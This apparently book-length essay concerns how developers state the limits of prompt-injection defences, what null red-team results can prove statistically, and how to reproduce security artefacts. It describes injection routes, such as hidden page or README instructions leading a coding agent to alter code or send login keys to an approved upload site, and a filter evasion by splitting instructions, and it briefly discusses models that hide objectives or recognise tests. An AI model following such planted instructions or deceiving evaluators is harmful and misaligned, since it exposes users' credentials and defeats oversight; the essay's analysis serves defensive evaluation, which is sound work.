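Small wording changes can make a non-claim much clearer. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) preserves OpenAI's February text, in which Lockdown Mode "does not deterministically prevent" injections from reaching the model. A reader could take this to mean that it usually prevents them. OpenAI's current help page omits "deterministically". OpenAI also weakened its claim about what the mode does prevent. In February, it described Lockdown Mode as "deterministically preventing" network requests that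 could carry data to an attacker. It now describes the mode as "limiting" those requests and does not guarantee that data cannot escape.

The non-claim should also be next to the claim it limits, because people who copy the claim are then more likely to copy the limit too. On the help page, the sentence about what Lockdown Mode does not prevent comes directly after the one about what it is for. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* repeated the limit in its subheading, and Engadget's *OpenAI rolls out a Lockdown Mode for extra protection* also included it. Two news stories about one feature are weak evidence, and the reporters might have found the limit anyway.

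Readers should be able to check a non-claim, or at least check whether their own setup is protected. For example, Anthropic gives Claude Code users commands for confirming that the sandbox is working. Users have to ask the agent to run each one, because commands they type themselves usually run outside the sandbox and so don't test it.

Finally, the non-claim should come with an alternative for the user. Microsoft says that Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel, are not meant for customers who may attack each other, and recommends a more strongly isolated kind of container for that case. Anthropic names the setting that makes Claude Code exit when the sandbox cannot start, and another that blocks access to the credential files.

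However, developers can use this kind of advice to excuse a poor default. If most users would want their login keys out of the agent's reach, the developer should consider blocking access by default and letting the few who need it turn it on. A non-claim is appropriate when the limit follows from what the product has to do, as with an assistant that must be able to edit code.

### How non-claims fail

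Boilerplate is the most familiar failure. Near the end of the ASL-3 report, Anthropic says it is not declaring "total assurance" against the threats it has described. A general disclaimer like this is useless on its own, but it does no harm there because the report gives specific exclusions elsewhere. OpenAI's list of what could still go wrong in Lockdown Mode also mixes specific and general items. It includes risk from enabled apps, which an administrator can do something about, and "newly discovered techniques", which nobody can do much about.

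A developer can also add so many exclusions that nothing remains of the claim. Suppose the coding assistant's developer wrote: "The sandbox prevents data theft, except through approved addresses, through commands that run outside it, or by methods unknown to us at release." The first two exceptions are acceptable if the developer explains them. The last makes the claim impossible to refute, because any new attack that succeeds was unknown at release.

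Anthropic's claim excludes non-universal jailbreaks but can still be tested, since outsiders can look for a universal one and the company pays for those it considers relevant. However, the claim depends heavily on the definition of a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic gives as a systematic strategy that can "reliably" get past the safeguards. Its main concern is jailbreaks that do not make the model much less capable. A company should fix in advance how reliable and how damaging a jailbreak must be to count. The set of test queries in Anthropic's bounty programme is a step towards this.

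An agent's developer could misuse the Common Criteria in a similar way. When a vendor cannot get the evidence to evaluate a third party's component, the standard treats that component as part of the product's environment, and the vendor states as a condition that it must work as intended. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model might use this rule to exclude the model from the evaluation. That would follow the form of the rule, but it would leave out the part of the agent most likely to act on a hidden instruction. Buyers should ask what the agent can still do if the model misbehaves.

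A security report misleads readers most when it states a limit accurately but far from the headline claim. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduces the Claude Code sandbox, says that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" and cannot affect the user's overall security. But according to the documentation, as of June 2026, a sandboxed command could by default read the user's login keys. If the user had also approved a domain where an attacker can receive uploads, an injected instruction could send the keys there. The claim might hold for a user who has configured everything well, but "fully isolated" does not tell readers that this configuration is necessary.

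In a milder case, the ASL-3 report describes Anthropic's new protections against misuse as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a footnote adds that the classifiers central to those protections at first covered only biological weapons. In a 2026 post about its policy, Anthropic describes the deployment standard as primarily about chemical and biological weapons and attackers with relatively modest resources. This description is closer to the footnote, and the earlier summary would have been better if it had been as precise.

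A system's limits are often hard to find because different people write the announcement, the documentation and the technical report. DSFB-Database, a small software package that looks for patterns in the signals databases emit, addresses this by storing seven non-claims as fixed text in its code. One is that the patterns it finds are not root causes. According to a comment in the code, the same words appear when the program starts, at the top of every report it produces and in the abstract of the accompanying paper. An automated test fails if the text changes, so that a reviewer can confirm the software and the paper match exactly.

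This takes little work, and the coding assistant's developer could do the same for its README and its announcement. But a test of the wording doesn't show whether the wording is still true. If the developer extended the filter to project files and forgot to update the list, the test would still pass because every copy would contain the same error.

### Three objections

One objection to non-claims is that listing what a defence misses helps attackers find its weaknesses. Rescorla and Korver reprint an old version of this argument from the security section of the standard for SMTP, the protocol that carries email. People disagreed about whether a mail server should announce its software and version, which helps with fixing faults but might also help someone plan an attack. Supporters of announcing them replied that securing the server is far better than hoping that hiding its identity will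 protect it. The standard leaves the choice to each site, but strongly encourages software makers to provide some way of getting the information.

Concealment also fails when attackers can learn the same thing by other means. Some sites switch off the SMTP command that confirms whether an address exists, but Rescorla and Korver doubt that this adds much protection, since another command often reveals it. Similarly, anyone who installs the coding assistant can see that it edits files, so attackers learn nothing new from a warning that injected instructions may change code. A programmer who hasn't thought about this risk may start reviewing changes after reading the warning.

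The objection is stronger when applied to details. Anthropic says in its ASL-3 report that it withheld specifics of the weapons threats it had prioritised, to avoid making misuse attempts more likely. A developer can usually disclose the kind of attack its system does not stop without publishing a working example. If a bug is already being fixed, a short delay in disclosing it may be justified, because attackers could use the information immediately and users could do little with it. The same reasoning does not justify silence about a permanent design limit.

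Another objection is that buyers will choose a competitor that admits nothing, but some evidence suggests that candour need not put people off. Willison (2026), who has written critically about prompt injection for years, quoted the sentence about what Lockdown Mode does not prevent and commented, "This looks really good to me." The SMTP standard describes its own protocol as inherently insecure because senders are easy to fake, yet people kept using email.

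Neither example settles the matter, because Willison is an unusually well-informed reader and email had no serious rival. Some buyers of the coding assistant probably will leave after reading that it is unsuitable for projects with live credentials. Those with such projects should leave, and selling to them could lead to a theft that costs the developer more than the sale was worth. The developer can also lose buyers to a competitor with the same weaknesses and a bolder announcement. It cannot prevent this by itself, but buyers can reduce the problem by asking every vendor the same six questions.

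The last objection is that non-claims only shift liability. "Users are responsible for allowing only trusted domains" does read like a legal disclaimer, and many users won't know that a reputable site can receive stolen data. Whether the objection is right depends on whether users have the knowledge and means to do what the developer asks. A developer that gives them the duty but neither of these is only shifting blame. Anthropic provides some of the knowledge by warning about github.com, and some of the means through its settings for administrators.

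### Misleading statements in US law

Stating what a system does not prevent may not protect its developer from legal responsibility for a misleading headline. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement describes deception as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. If a seller targets a particular group, the commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the statement.

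The commission says in the same document that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression, and that accurate text may not correct a false headline because reasonable people may read only the headline. Its separate policy on advertising requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Whether "prevents prompt injection" is deceptive depends on what programmers would take it to mean. But a developer that relies on a limitation stated in its documentation to correct the slogan takes a risk it could avoid by changing the slogan.

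California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is much narrower in subject. It prohibits developers of the most computationally demanding AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. For the largest of these companies, the prohibition also covers statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

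SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That definition could cover a claim about defences against weapons misuse, such as those in the ASL-3 report, but almost certainly not a claim about how a coding assistant handles hostile web pages, even if the company were large enough for the law to apply. Neither law gives developers a list of non-claims to publish, so the coding assistant's developer has to write its own.

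### The coding assistant's non-claims

The developer goes through the six kinds and writes one entry for each. It includes only known limits, and puts untested matters, such as pages in other languages, in a separate list. The text reads:

These limits apply to model snapshot 2.1 with filter 1.4 and sandbox 1.2, running on your own machine.

1. **Code in your project.** A hidden instruction that gets past the filter can change code in the open project. The sandbox allows this because the assistant has to edit your files. Review every change before you run or share the code, because once you run it yourself it has your permissions and the sandbox no longer confines it.
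2. **Files that did not come from a web page.** The filter scans web pages only. It does not scan files already in your project, including those that arrive with an installed package. Open unfamiliar packages in a separate project that contains nothing you need to protect.
3. **Addresses you approve.** The sandbox allows connections to every address on your approved list and does not inspect what they carry. If you approve a site where anyone can receive uploads, a command can send your project files there. Approve only the addresses a task needs, and remove them afterwards.
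4. **Wrong answers.** The sandbox limits what commands can reach. It does not check whether an answer is correct, and a hidden instruction can make the assistant recommend an unsafe library. Check any security advice against a source you trust.
5. **People who can use your account.** Anyone who can change the assistant's settings can turn off both protections. Do not share your account, and if you manage machines for others, lock these settings.
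6. **Jailbreaks.** The filter does not examine what the user types, so it does not stop a user from persuading the model to write harmful code. If you give the assistant to people you do not trust, add your own controls on what they may do with it.

The entry about project code comes first because it affects every user. The entries about the user's account and jailbreaks come last because they matter mainly to organisations. The service that runs on a customer's build server needs its own list, starting with the fact that it runs without the sandbox.

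The developer can confirm several of these limits in an afternoon. A script that takes the model's place should be able to add a line to a project file. The same script should be able to send a dummy file to an upload site after the tester approves the address. For the second entry, the tester hides an instruction in a package's README, has the assistant open it, and checks that the filter's log has no record of a scan. If any test gives a different result, the developer has misunderstood the product and needs to rewrite the entry.

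The announcement has no room for all six limits, but it should state the first one directly after the test result. The developer could add, "An instruction that gets past our filter can still change code in your project, so review each change before you run it," and then link to the full list. A reporter who copies only the first paragraph will then still tell readers about the limit most likely to hurt them.

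## Stating what the tests did not establish

The coding assistant's developer still has to write its separate list of what it did not test. Pages in other languages are an easy entry. The entry on the headline result is harder, because a defence that occasionally fails could easily produce a null result, meaning a test in which no attack succeeded, just as a perfect defence would.

### What zero successes can support

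If each hostile page has the same probability p of causing an unauthorised action, independently of the other pages, the assistant gets through n pages safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, it would get through all 1,000 pages in only about one in 23,000 tests, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. At p = 0.1%, it would get through all 1,000 about 37% of the time, so a clean result would not rule that rate out.

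The developer can turn this into an upper bound by finding the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 trials with no successes, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.30%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one success. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 0.37%, so the developer should say which it is reporting. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not the probability that this assistant's rate is below 0.30%, which also depends on which rates were likely before the test.

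The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. This gives 0.3% for 1,000 trials and 3% for 100. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If the assistant's users together load 100,000 pages a day that carry hidden instructions like those in the test, an attack success rate at the upper bound of 0.30% would mean about 300 successful attacks a day. The test results are also consistent with zero successful attacks.

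The formula doesn't suit the sandbox test, because the sandbox applies a fixed rule and repeating an attempt should give the same outcome. With 20 of 20 connections blocked, the formula gives a bound of 13.9%, as if each new connection might have that chance of getting through. The developer would learn more by trying other kinds of connection than by adding addresses to the list.

### What counts as one trial

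The bound of 0.30% assumes 1,000 independent trials, but the developer wrote its pages as 10 variants of each of 100 templates. A filter that recognises a template will probably catch all 10 variants. If all the variants of a template behave alike, the test amounts to only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 2.95%.

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes are for variants of the same template. It is 0 if variants are no more alike than any other pages and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template. With 10 variants per template and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 1,000 pages provide about as much information as 526 independent ones.

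Kaur warns against putting that 526 into the exact formula, which is defined for a whole number of independent trials. Evaluators should instead report the exact bound for the actual count, and beside it a bound from a model that represents the clustering. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each template its own success rate. For the 1,000 clean pages it produces these bounds:

| Correlation within templates (ρ) | One-sided 95% upper bound | Successes per 100,000 hostile pages, at the bound |
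|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 0.43% | 430 |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 1,020 |
| 1 | 2.95% | 2,950 |

The developer cannot estimate ρ from its own results, because 1,000 identical outcomes contain no information about whether variants tend to agree. Kaur accepts an upper limit on ρ instead of an estimate. The cautious choice is to assume ρ is 1 and report 2.95%, unless another test in which some attacks succeed shows that the variants behave differently from each other.

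Published results can also be hard to interpret because of the trial unit, which is whatever is counted as one independent attempt. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

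In an adaptive attack, the whole campaign counts as one trial. An expert who sends 100 probes, adjusting each one based on the result of the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method by counting each probe as a trial. If five independent campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a sixth would succeed is still 45%.

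### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

An upper bound rules out high rates, but a buyer may also want to know how much the test should raise their confidence. Kaur's single-author preprint, published in July 2026, offers a way to calculate this. Kaur uses elementary statistics and claims no mathematical novelty. The preprint's contribution is to work out what a developer can claim from those statistics.

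Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p_u and an acceptable one p_s. A clean result has probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ under one and (1 − p_s)ⁿ under the other. Dividing them gives the likelihood ratio:

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The reader multiplies their earlier odds of elevated risk by Λ. A value near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, and a value near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one, because 50% is the reduction that safety reports claim most often.

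A clean result on a given number of prompts is weaker evidence against elevated risk when the harm is rarer. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on that many prompts gives a Λ of 0.77, and a reader who started at even odds still gives elevated risk a probability of about 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, that probability falls to about 7%.

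The trial count matters just as much for the coding assistant. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, 1,000 independent trials would give a likelihood ratio of 0.0065, which is strong evidence against elevated risk. If there are really only 100 independent trials, the ratio is 0.60, and a reader who started at even odds would still put the probability of elevated risk at 38%.

The ratio needs to be smaller for a buyer who starts out more suspicious or has more to lose by wrongly trusting the assistant. For example, a buyer who starts from even odds and thinks that mistake would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should want a ratio of 0.01 or less.

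Kaur also calculates false certification, the chance that a system with a given harm rate passes without a single failure. Keeping it below 5% takes 299 trials at a harm rate of 1%, and 2,995 at 0.1%. Kaur puts these results together in a "claims ladder", which gives the number of independent clean trials that each claim requires:

| What the developer may claim | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
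|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the rate | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of elevated risk have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

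With 1,000 independent trials, the coding assistant's developer could make every claim in the 1% column but could state only an upper bound in the other columns. With 100 trials, it could state only an upper bound in every column. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the practical maximum. Even with that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For those harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence, which for the coding assistant would include the design of the sandbox.

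The ladder's main weakness is that someone has to choose which harm-rate column to use. Kaur assumes harm rates taken from sparse published estimates and describes them as defensible rather than authoritative. As with any pass mark, the developer should set the rate before testing, based on what its users could tolerate, and publish it.

### Whether the attacks could have succeeded

A test in which every attack fails is little evidence of security if the attacks were too weak to work on any system. Kaur therefore asks for a positive control, a reference system that the evaluator knows to be vulnerable, and for the report to include how often the attacks succeed against it. The evaluator also needs the success rate against an acceptable system, because an attack that succeeds against every system cannot distinguish good ones from bad ones.

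Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a single failed campaign reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark for a harm with a 0.1% rate would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much. If the campaign's success rates were instead 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns together would be weaker evidence than the one failure in the first example.

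The ninefold figure holds only if there are just two possibilities. A system that such a campaign would break 30% of the time fits neither, and it would survive five campaigns about 17% of the time. The rate against acceptable systems is also hard to measure, as Kaur acknowledges.

The coding assistant's developer already has a possible control, the same assistant with its filter and sandbox off. In the earlier example, the unprotected model ignored the hidden instructions on 970 of the 1,000 pages. Suppose the developer finds that the other 30 pages are every variant of three templates. This suggests that variants of a template behave alike, so the trials should be counted as 100.

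The other 97 templates fail against the model alone, so they are evidence about the whole product but not about the filter and sandbox. Only three templates tested whether those two defences would stop an attack that the model would otherwise follow. None of the three succeeded, but with so few trials, the upper bound on the success rate of such attacks is 63%.

### Attacks unlike those in the test

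Each of these bounds applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the filter misses every instruction that an attacker splits between two paragraphs, and none of the 100 templates splits an instruction this way. The test would find no failures, however many variants of the templates the developer wrote, yet an attacker who discovered the trick could succeed every time. Kaur argues more generally that finding no failures on one set of inputs places no limit on the failure rate for another, unless someone can justify an assumption linking the two.

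An adaptive attacker deliberately breaks that link. The bound describes an average over the developer's pages, but an attacker needs only one page that works and can then copy it across many sites. Adding more templates in the same style would lower the bound without making the test more like such an attack, which is partly why adaptive re-tests have broken published defences.

Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't resemble ordinary use, but they could still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

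Even without an attacker, a test on fixed questions can support two different claims. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of those questions. They evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

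Their work concerns correct answers, but the distinction also applies to attacks. If the developer only wants to claim something about its 1,000 pages, it should run each page several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. If it wants to claim something about similar pages, it needs more templates. The 2.95% bound is a claim about similar pages, and it rests on the assumption that the 100 templates are a random sample of similar attacks. The developer wrote whatever came to mind, so "similar" should mean only similar to what this team would write.

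Keller and colleagues recommend statistical models that can separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the AI models they tested averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On one, a word-problem task, they answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more between questions. The same kind of analysis could show whether a defence fails often on a few attack templates or occasionally on all of them. It would need some successful attacks, so it could not be applied to 1,000 attempts that all failed.

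### Comparing success rates

Developers also use attack success rates to claim that a product is safer than a rival or its previous version. Chouldechova and colleagues say such a comparison is meaningful when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

A comparison can lack conceptual coherence, as in a published study of two jailbreak methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. But for each request, its own method had 392 responses from which to choose the most promising, while the established one had only one. If each response has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time.

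Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could achieve by sending 160 unmodified requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses highly varied. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though the two studies scored responses differently. The coding assistant's test also used one attempt per page, but an attacker whose page is read by 500 users gets 500 attempts.

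Flawed test items can make a measurement invalid. Those 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it has done nothing wrong, yet the test counts the answer as a successful attack.

Scoring errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and an automated judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates could still be 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack method.

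MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* describes a benchmark that compares a system's behaviour before and during attacks, using the same evaluators for both to keep the scores comparable. This removes one source of error, but the same evaluator can still make different mistakes on ordinary and attacked responses. The benchmark also uses publicly known jailbreaks rather than adaptive attacks.

Scoring errors also affect null results. If the coding assistant's scoring rule detects only 80% of successful attacks, an upper bound of 2.95% on the rate of detected successes becomes about 3.7% for all successes. The developer could estimate the detection rate by planting known successes in the logs and counting how many the rule detects.

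A valid comparison of two systems may still need more data than a bound on one system's harm rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. A test using AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect that fall less than a quarter of the time.

Checks on benchmarks can be unreliable too. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) examines audits that slightly alter test questions to see whether a benchmark measures what it should. The researchers found that an audit's conclusions could come from implementation details that don't show in the reported numbers. When they applied a six-point check to their own audit of five safety benchmarks and two models, none of the results qualified as confirmatory. This was a small case study, but it supports publishing the test code as well as the score.

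### Properties that outputs cannot reveal

Some claims would remain unsupported no matter how many prompts a developer tried. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examine claims that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides an objective or a tendency to deceive during testing produces the same record as a model without one. In Kaur's terms, the likelihood ratio is 1, and running more trials does not change it.

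Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access to a model that laws and guidelines implicitly assume and the access that outside evaluators usually get. This access ranges from sending inputs and reading outputs to examining the model's internals and beyond. In their seven main cases, which include the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, evaluators never have enough access to check every claim. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it, though a fragile claim may still be true.

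Their assessment involves judgement about what access evaluators should have, and they checked only 4 of the 21 instruments in their full inventory against the primary legal text. They also say their claim of a widening gap is qualitative.

They propose that evaluators add evidence from inside the model, such as results from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. They concede that a probe can give reproducible results without detecting what it is meant to detect, and they want a voluntary trial before any mandate.

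Evaluators do not need this access for every claim. Seth and Sankarapu judge that behavioural tests are often adequate for moderate-consequence properties such as bias and specified robustness. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) supports this view for one kind of bias, a model's fairness gap. Greater access to the model improved estimates of the gap only marginally, and data and computing power mattered more.

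Behavioural tests can readily support the claim that the coding assistant took no unauthorised action on 1,000 pages, but not the claim that it would behave the same way outside a test. The pages were in a test project, and nobody checked whether the model recognised it as one, so that question belongs on the list of untested matters.

### What a modest test can show

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), an independent research group, is more pessimistic about security testing in general. According to the institute's summary, *No Security Meter for AI* (BIML, 2026) argues that benchmarks do not work for measuring AI capabilities, let alone security. In its announcement, BIML (2026) quotes co-author Gary McGraw calling penetration testing, in which hired hackers attack a system, a "badness-ometer" that tops out at "who knows?" Such a test can reveal security problems, but passing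 it does not show that a system is secure.

BIML compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry focused on one kind of bug and penetration testing. Software security later moved towards examining code, design and the development process. BIML wants AI developers to find out which such activities reliably reduce risk, and to study what happens inside models. It would use benchmarks to compare models on specific tasks, but never treat a score as a security rating. That is sensible, though Chouldechova and colleagues show that comparisons also need care.

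*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which came out of a workshop on autonomous agents in computer security, identifies three classes of weakness in benchmarks for security agents and proposes countermeasures. It recommends that researchers treat these benchmarks as sceptically as any other system that comes with a security claim.

Even a small test can rule out common failures. If the coding assistant failed on one template in 20, it would pass all 100 trials only 0.6% of the time. If it does pass them all, its developer can reasonably rule out a failure rate that high for attacks of this kind. If the previous version failed on one template in 10, the test has also shown a real improvement.

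Kaur considers calling benchmarks worthless an overcorrection. After early drug trials missed serious harms, medical researchers kept running trials and learned to calculate what a trial of a given size could show. Kaur would like AI developers to do the same, and finds existing benchmarks large enough to detect harms that occur at a rate of around 1%.

Kaur also calculates that, at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong as evidence as a single harmful response. About five harmful responses would be expected at that rate, so seeing only one is itself evidence for the safer hypothesis. The calculation therefore does not show that a clean test outweighs a known failure. A successful prompt injection also gives attackers a page they can reuse, and the developer has to report the injection however low the overall rate is.

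### Writing up the coding assistant's result

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields to complete for each category of harm. They include the trial unit, exact counts, both kinds of upper bound, the results of the positive control, the claim that the ladder allows, and how attacks from families held out of the main test perform. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the disclosures reported how far the trials depended on each other.

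Kaur says developers already have the necessary data. They do have the counts, but few will know how often their attacks succeed against an acceptable system. The coding assistant's developer can mark that field "not measured" and still complete most of the others.

A results paragraph that ignored all this might read:

> We attacked our assistant 1,000 times and it blocked every attack. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that it is secure against prompt injection, making it safer than competing products.

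"Blocked" credits the defences with stopping attacks that mostly failed against the unprotected model. The 95% belongs to an upper bound that the paragraph never gives, and the developer tested no competing product. A better version is longer, but a reader can check each sentence against the test:

> Version 2.1, with filter 1.4 and sandbox 1.2 on, took no unauthorised action on 1,000 English-language web pages containing hidden instructions. We wrote 10 variants of each of 100 templates and ran each page once. Variants of a template tend to behave alike, so we count each template as one trial. This gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.95% on the rate of successful attacks that our scoring would detect on pages of this kind. If all 1,000 pages were independent, the bound would be 0.30%. With the filter and sandbox off, attacks succeeded on only 30 pages, all from three templates, so we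 know little about how often those two defences stop an attack that the model would otherwise follow. We did not revise any template to get past the filter, and the bound does not apply to attackers who revise theirs. We have not tested other languages, measured how many successful attacks our scoring misses, or checked whether the model recognised that it was in a test.

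## Preparing a package for independent reproduction

A reader can compare the developer's results paragraph with the test only if the developer releases the pages, the logs and the scoring rule. These materials show only what happened in the developer's own test. To find out whether the result holds elsewhere, someone outside the company has to rerun the test, and how easily they can do so depends on what the developer puts in the package.

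### Repeated, reproduced and replicated

*Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), defines three terms for getting a result again. A result is repeatable if the original researchers can reliably get it again, reproducible if an independent group can get it using the researchers' own artefacts, and replicable if an independent group can get it using artefacts it developed completely independently.

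The coding assistant's developer repeats its test by running the 1,000 pages a second time. An outside team reproduces the test by running the same pages with the developer's test harness (the software and settings that run the tests and score the results). To replicate the test, the team would write its own hostile pages and its own scoring rule. If the developer's scoring rule misses some successful attacks, a reproduction will miss them too, but a replication may find them.

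ACM swapped two of these terms in 2020 to match their use in other sciences, so readers of older papers should check when a badge was issued. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), badges issued up to 14 May 2020 keep their old meanings. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore means what "Results Reproduced" means now.

ACM recommends three separate kinds of badge for research papers. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, bases its own badges on ACM's and explains the criteria in more detail:

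- **Artifacts Available** means that the authors have put the artefacts in a permanent public archive. The artefacts don't have to work, and even ones that partly contradict the paper can qualify.
- **Artifacts Evaluated** means that reviewers found the artefacts documented, complete, relevant to the paper and able to run. The authors have to give reviewers access, but not the public. A higher level of this badge, "Reusable", requires artefacts that other people can easily adapt.
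- **Results Validated** means that someone other than the authors obtained the main results. The numbers may differ within a tolerance that is acceptable for that type of experiment, as long as the differences don't change the paper's main claims.

A package can earn any of these badges without the others. The developer could publish all 1,000 pages with a harness that crashes on every machine except the developer's. It could give a working harness to one reviewer and no one else. Or it could publish a working harness that records 40 successful attacks when an outsider runs it.

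At recent security conferences, fewer artefacts were judged functional than available, and fewer still were reproduced. The website secartifacts, which publishes artefact evaluations from these conferences, lists 114 artefacts for NDSS 2026, of which 112 were available, 97 functional and 70 reproduced. For the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, it lists 56 available, 46 functional and 37 reproduced. Some of the drop occurs because authors don't always request every badge. At NDSS 2025, 45 of 63 artefacts earned the reproduced badge, but secartifacts reports that this was 90% of those whose authors requested it.

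### How often reproduction succeeds

Those figures describe authors who volunteered for a check. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022, whether or not their authors had volunteered. Only 298 of the papers came with code. The code for 56% of those did not run at all, and only 20% had code that ran and gave the paper's results, which is about 60 papers, or 8% of the 744.

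The researchers spent at most an hour trying to get each artefact to work and trained models for at most ten hours, so some of the artefacts that failed might have worked with more effort. Authors could have prevented most of the problems the researchers describe. They often left out files or didn't say which version of a software package their code needed. In 13% of artefacts, the README contained only a title. One paper claimed a performance improvement, but its program only printed "DONE!".

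An earlier study gives a much higher figure. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) reports that Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers and fully succeeded with about two thirds. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference. Raff wrote new code from the papers' descriptions, which ACM would now call replication, so the two figures measure different things. Raff's result suggests that the developer should describe its method well enough for someone to rebuild the test without the package.

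Review by a conference committee seems to help, but an artefact that passes can stop working soon afterwards. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tried to reuse 97 artefacts that had earned a Results-Reproduced badge and succeeded with 43 (44%). About 12% had disappeared or lacked essential parts. Others needed hardware or software that the researchers couldn't easily obtain, or did not run within an hour. In *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, an account of the study for the researchers' institute, Ballon (2026) reports that three artefacts stopped working four months after the team had used them successfully.

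Part of the difference may come from the help that reviewers receive. USENIX, which runs another leading security conference, set aside four weeks in its 2025 schedule for reviewers to discuss artefacts with their authors. Mirkovic and colleagues did not contact the authors, so their experience is closer to that of a customer who downloads the coding assistant's package a year after release, when the engineer who wrote the harness may have left.

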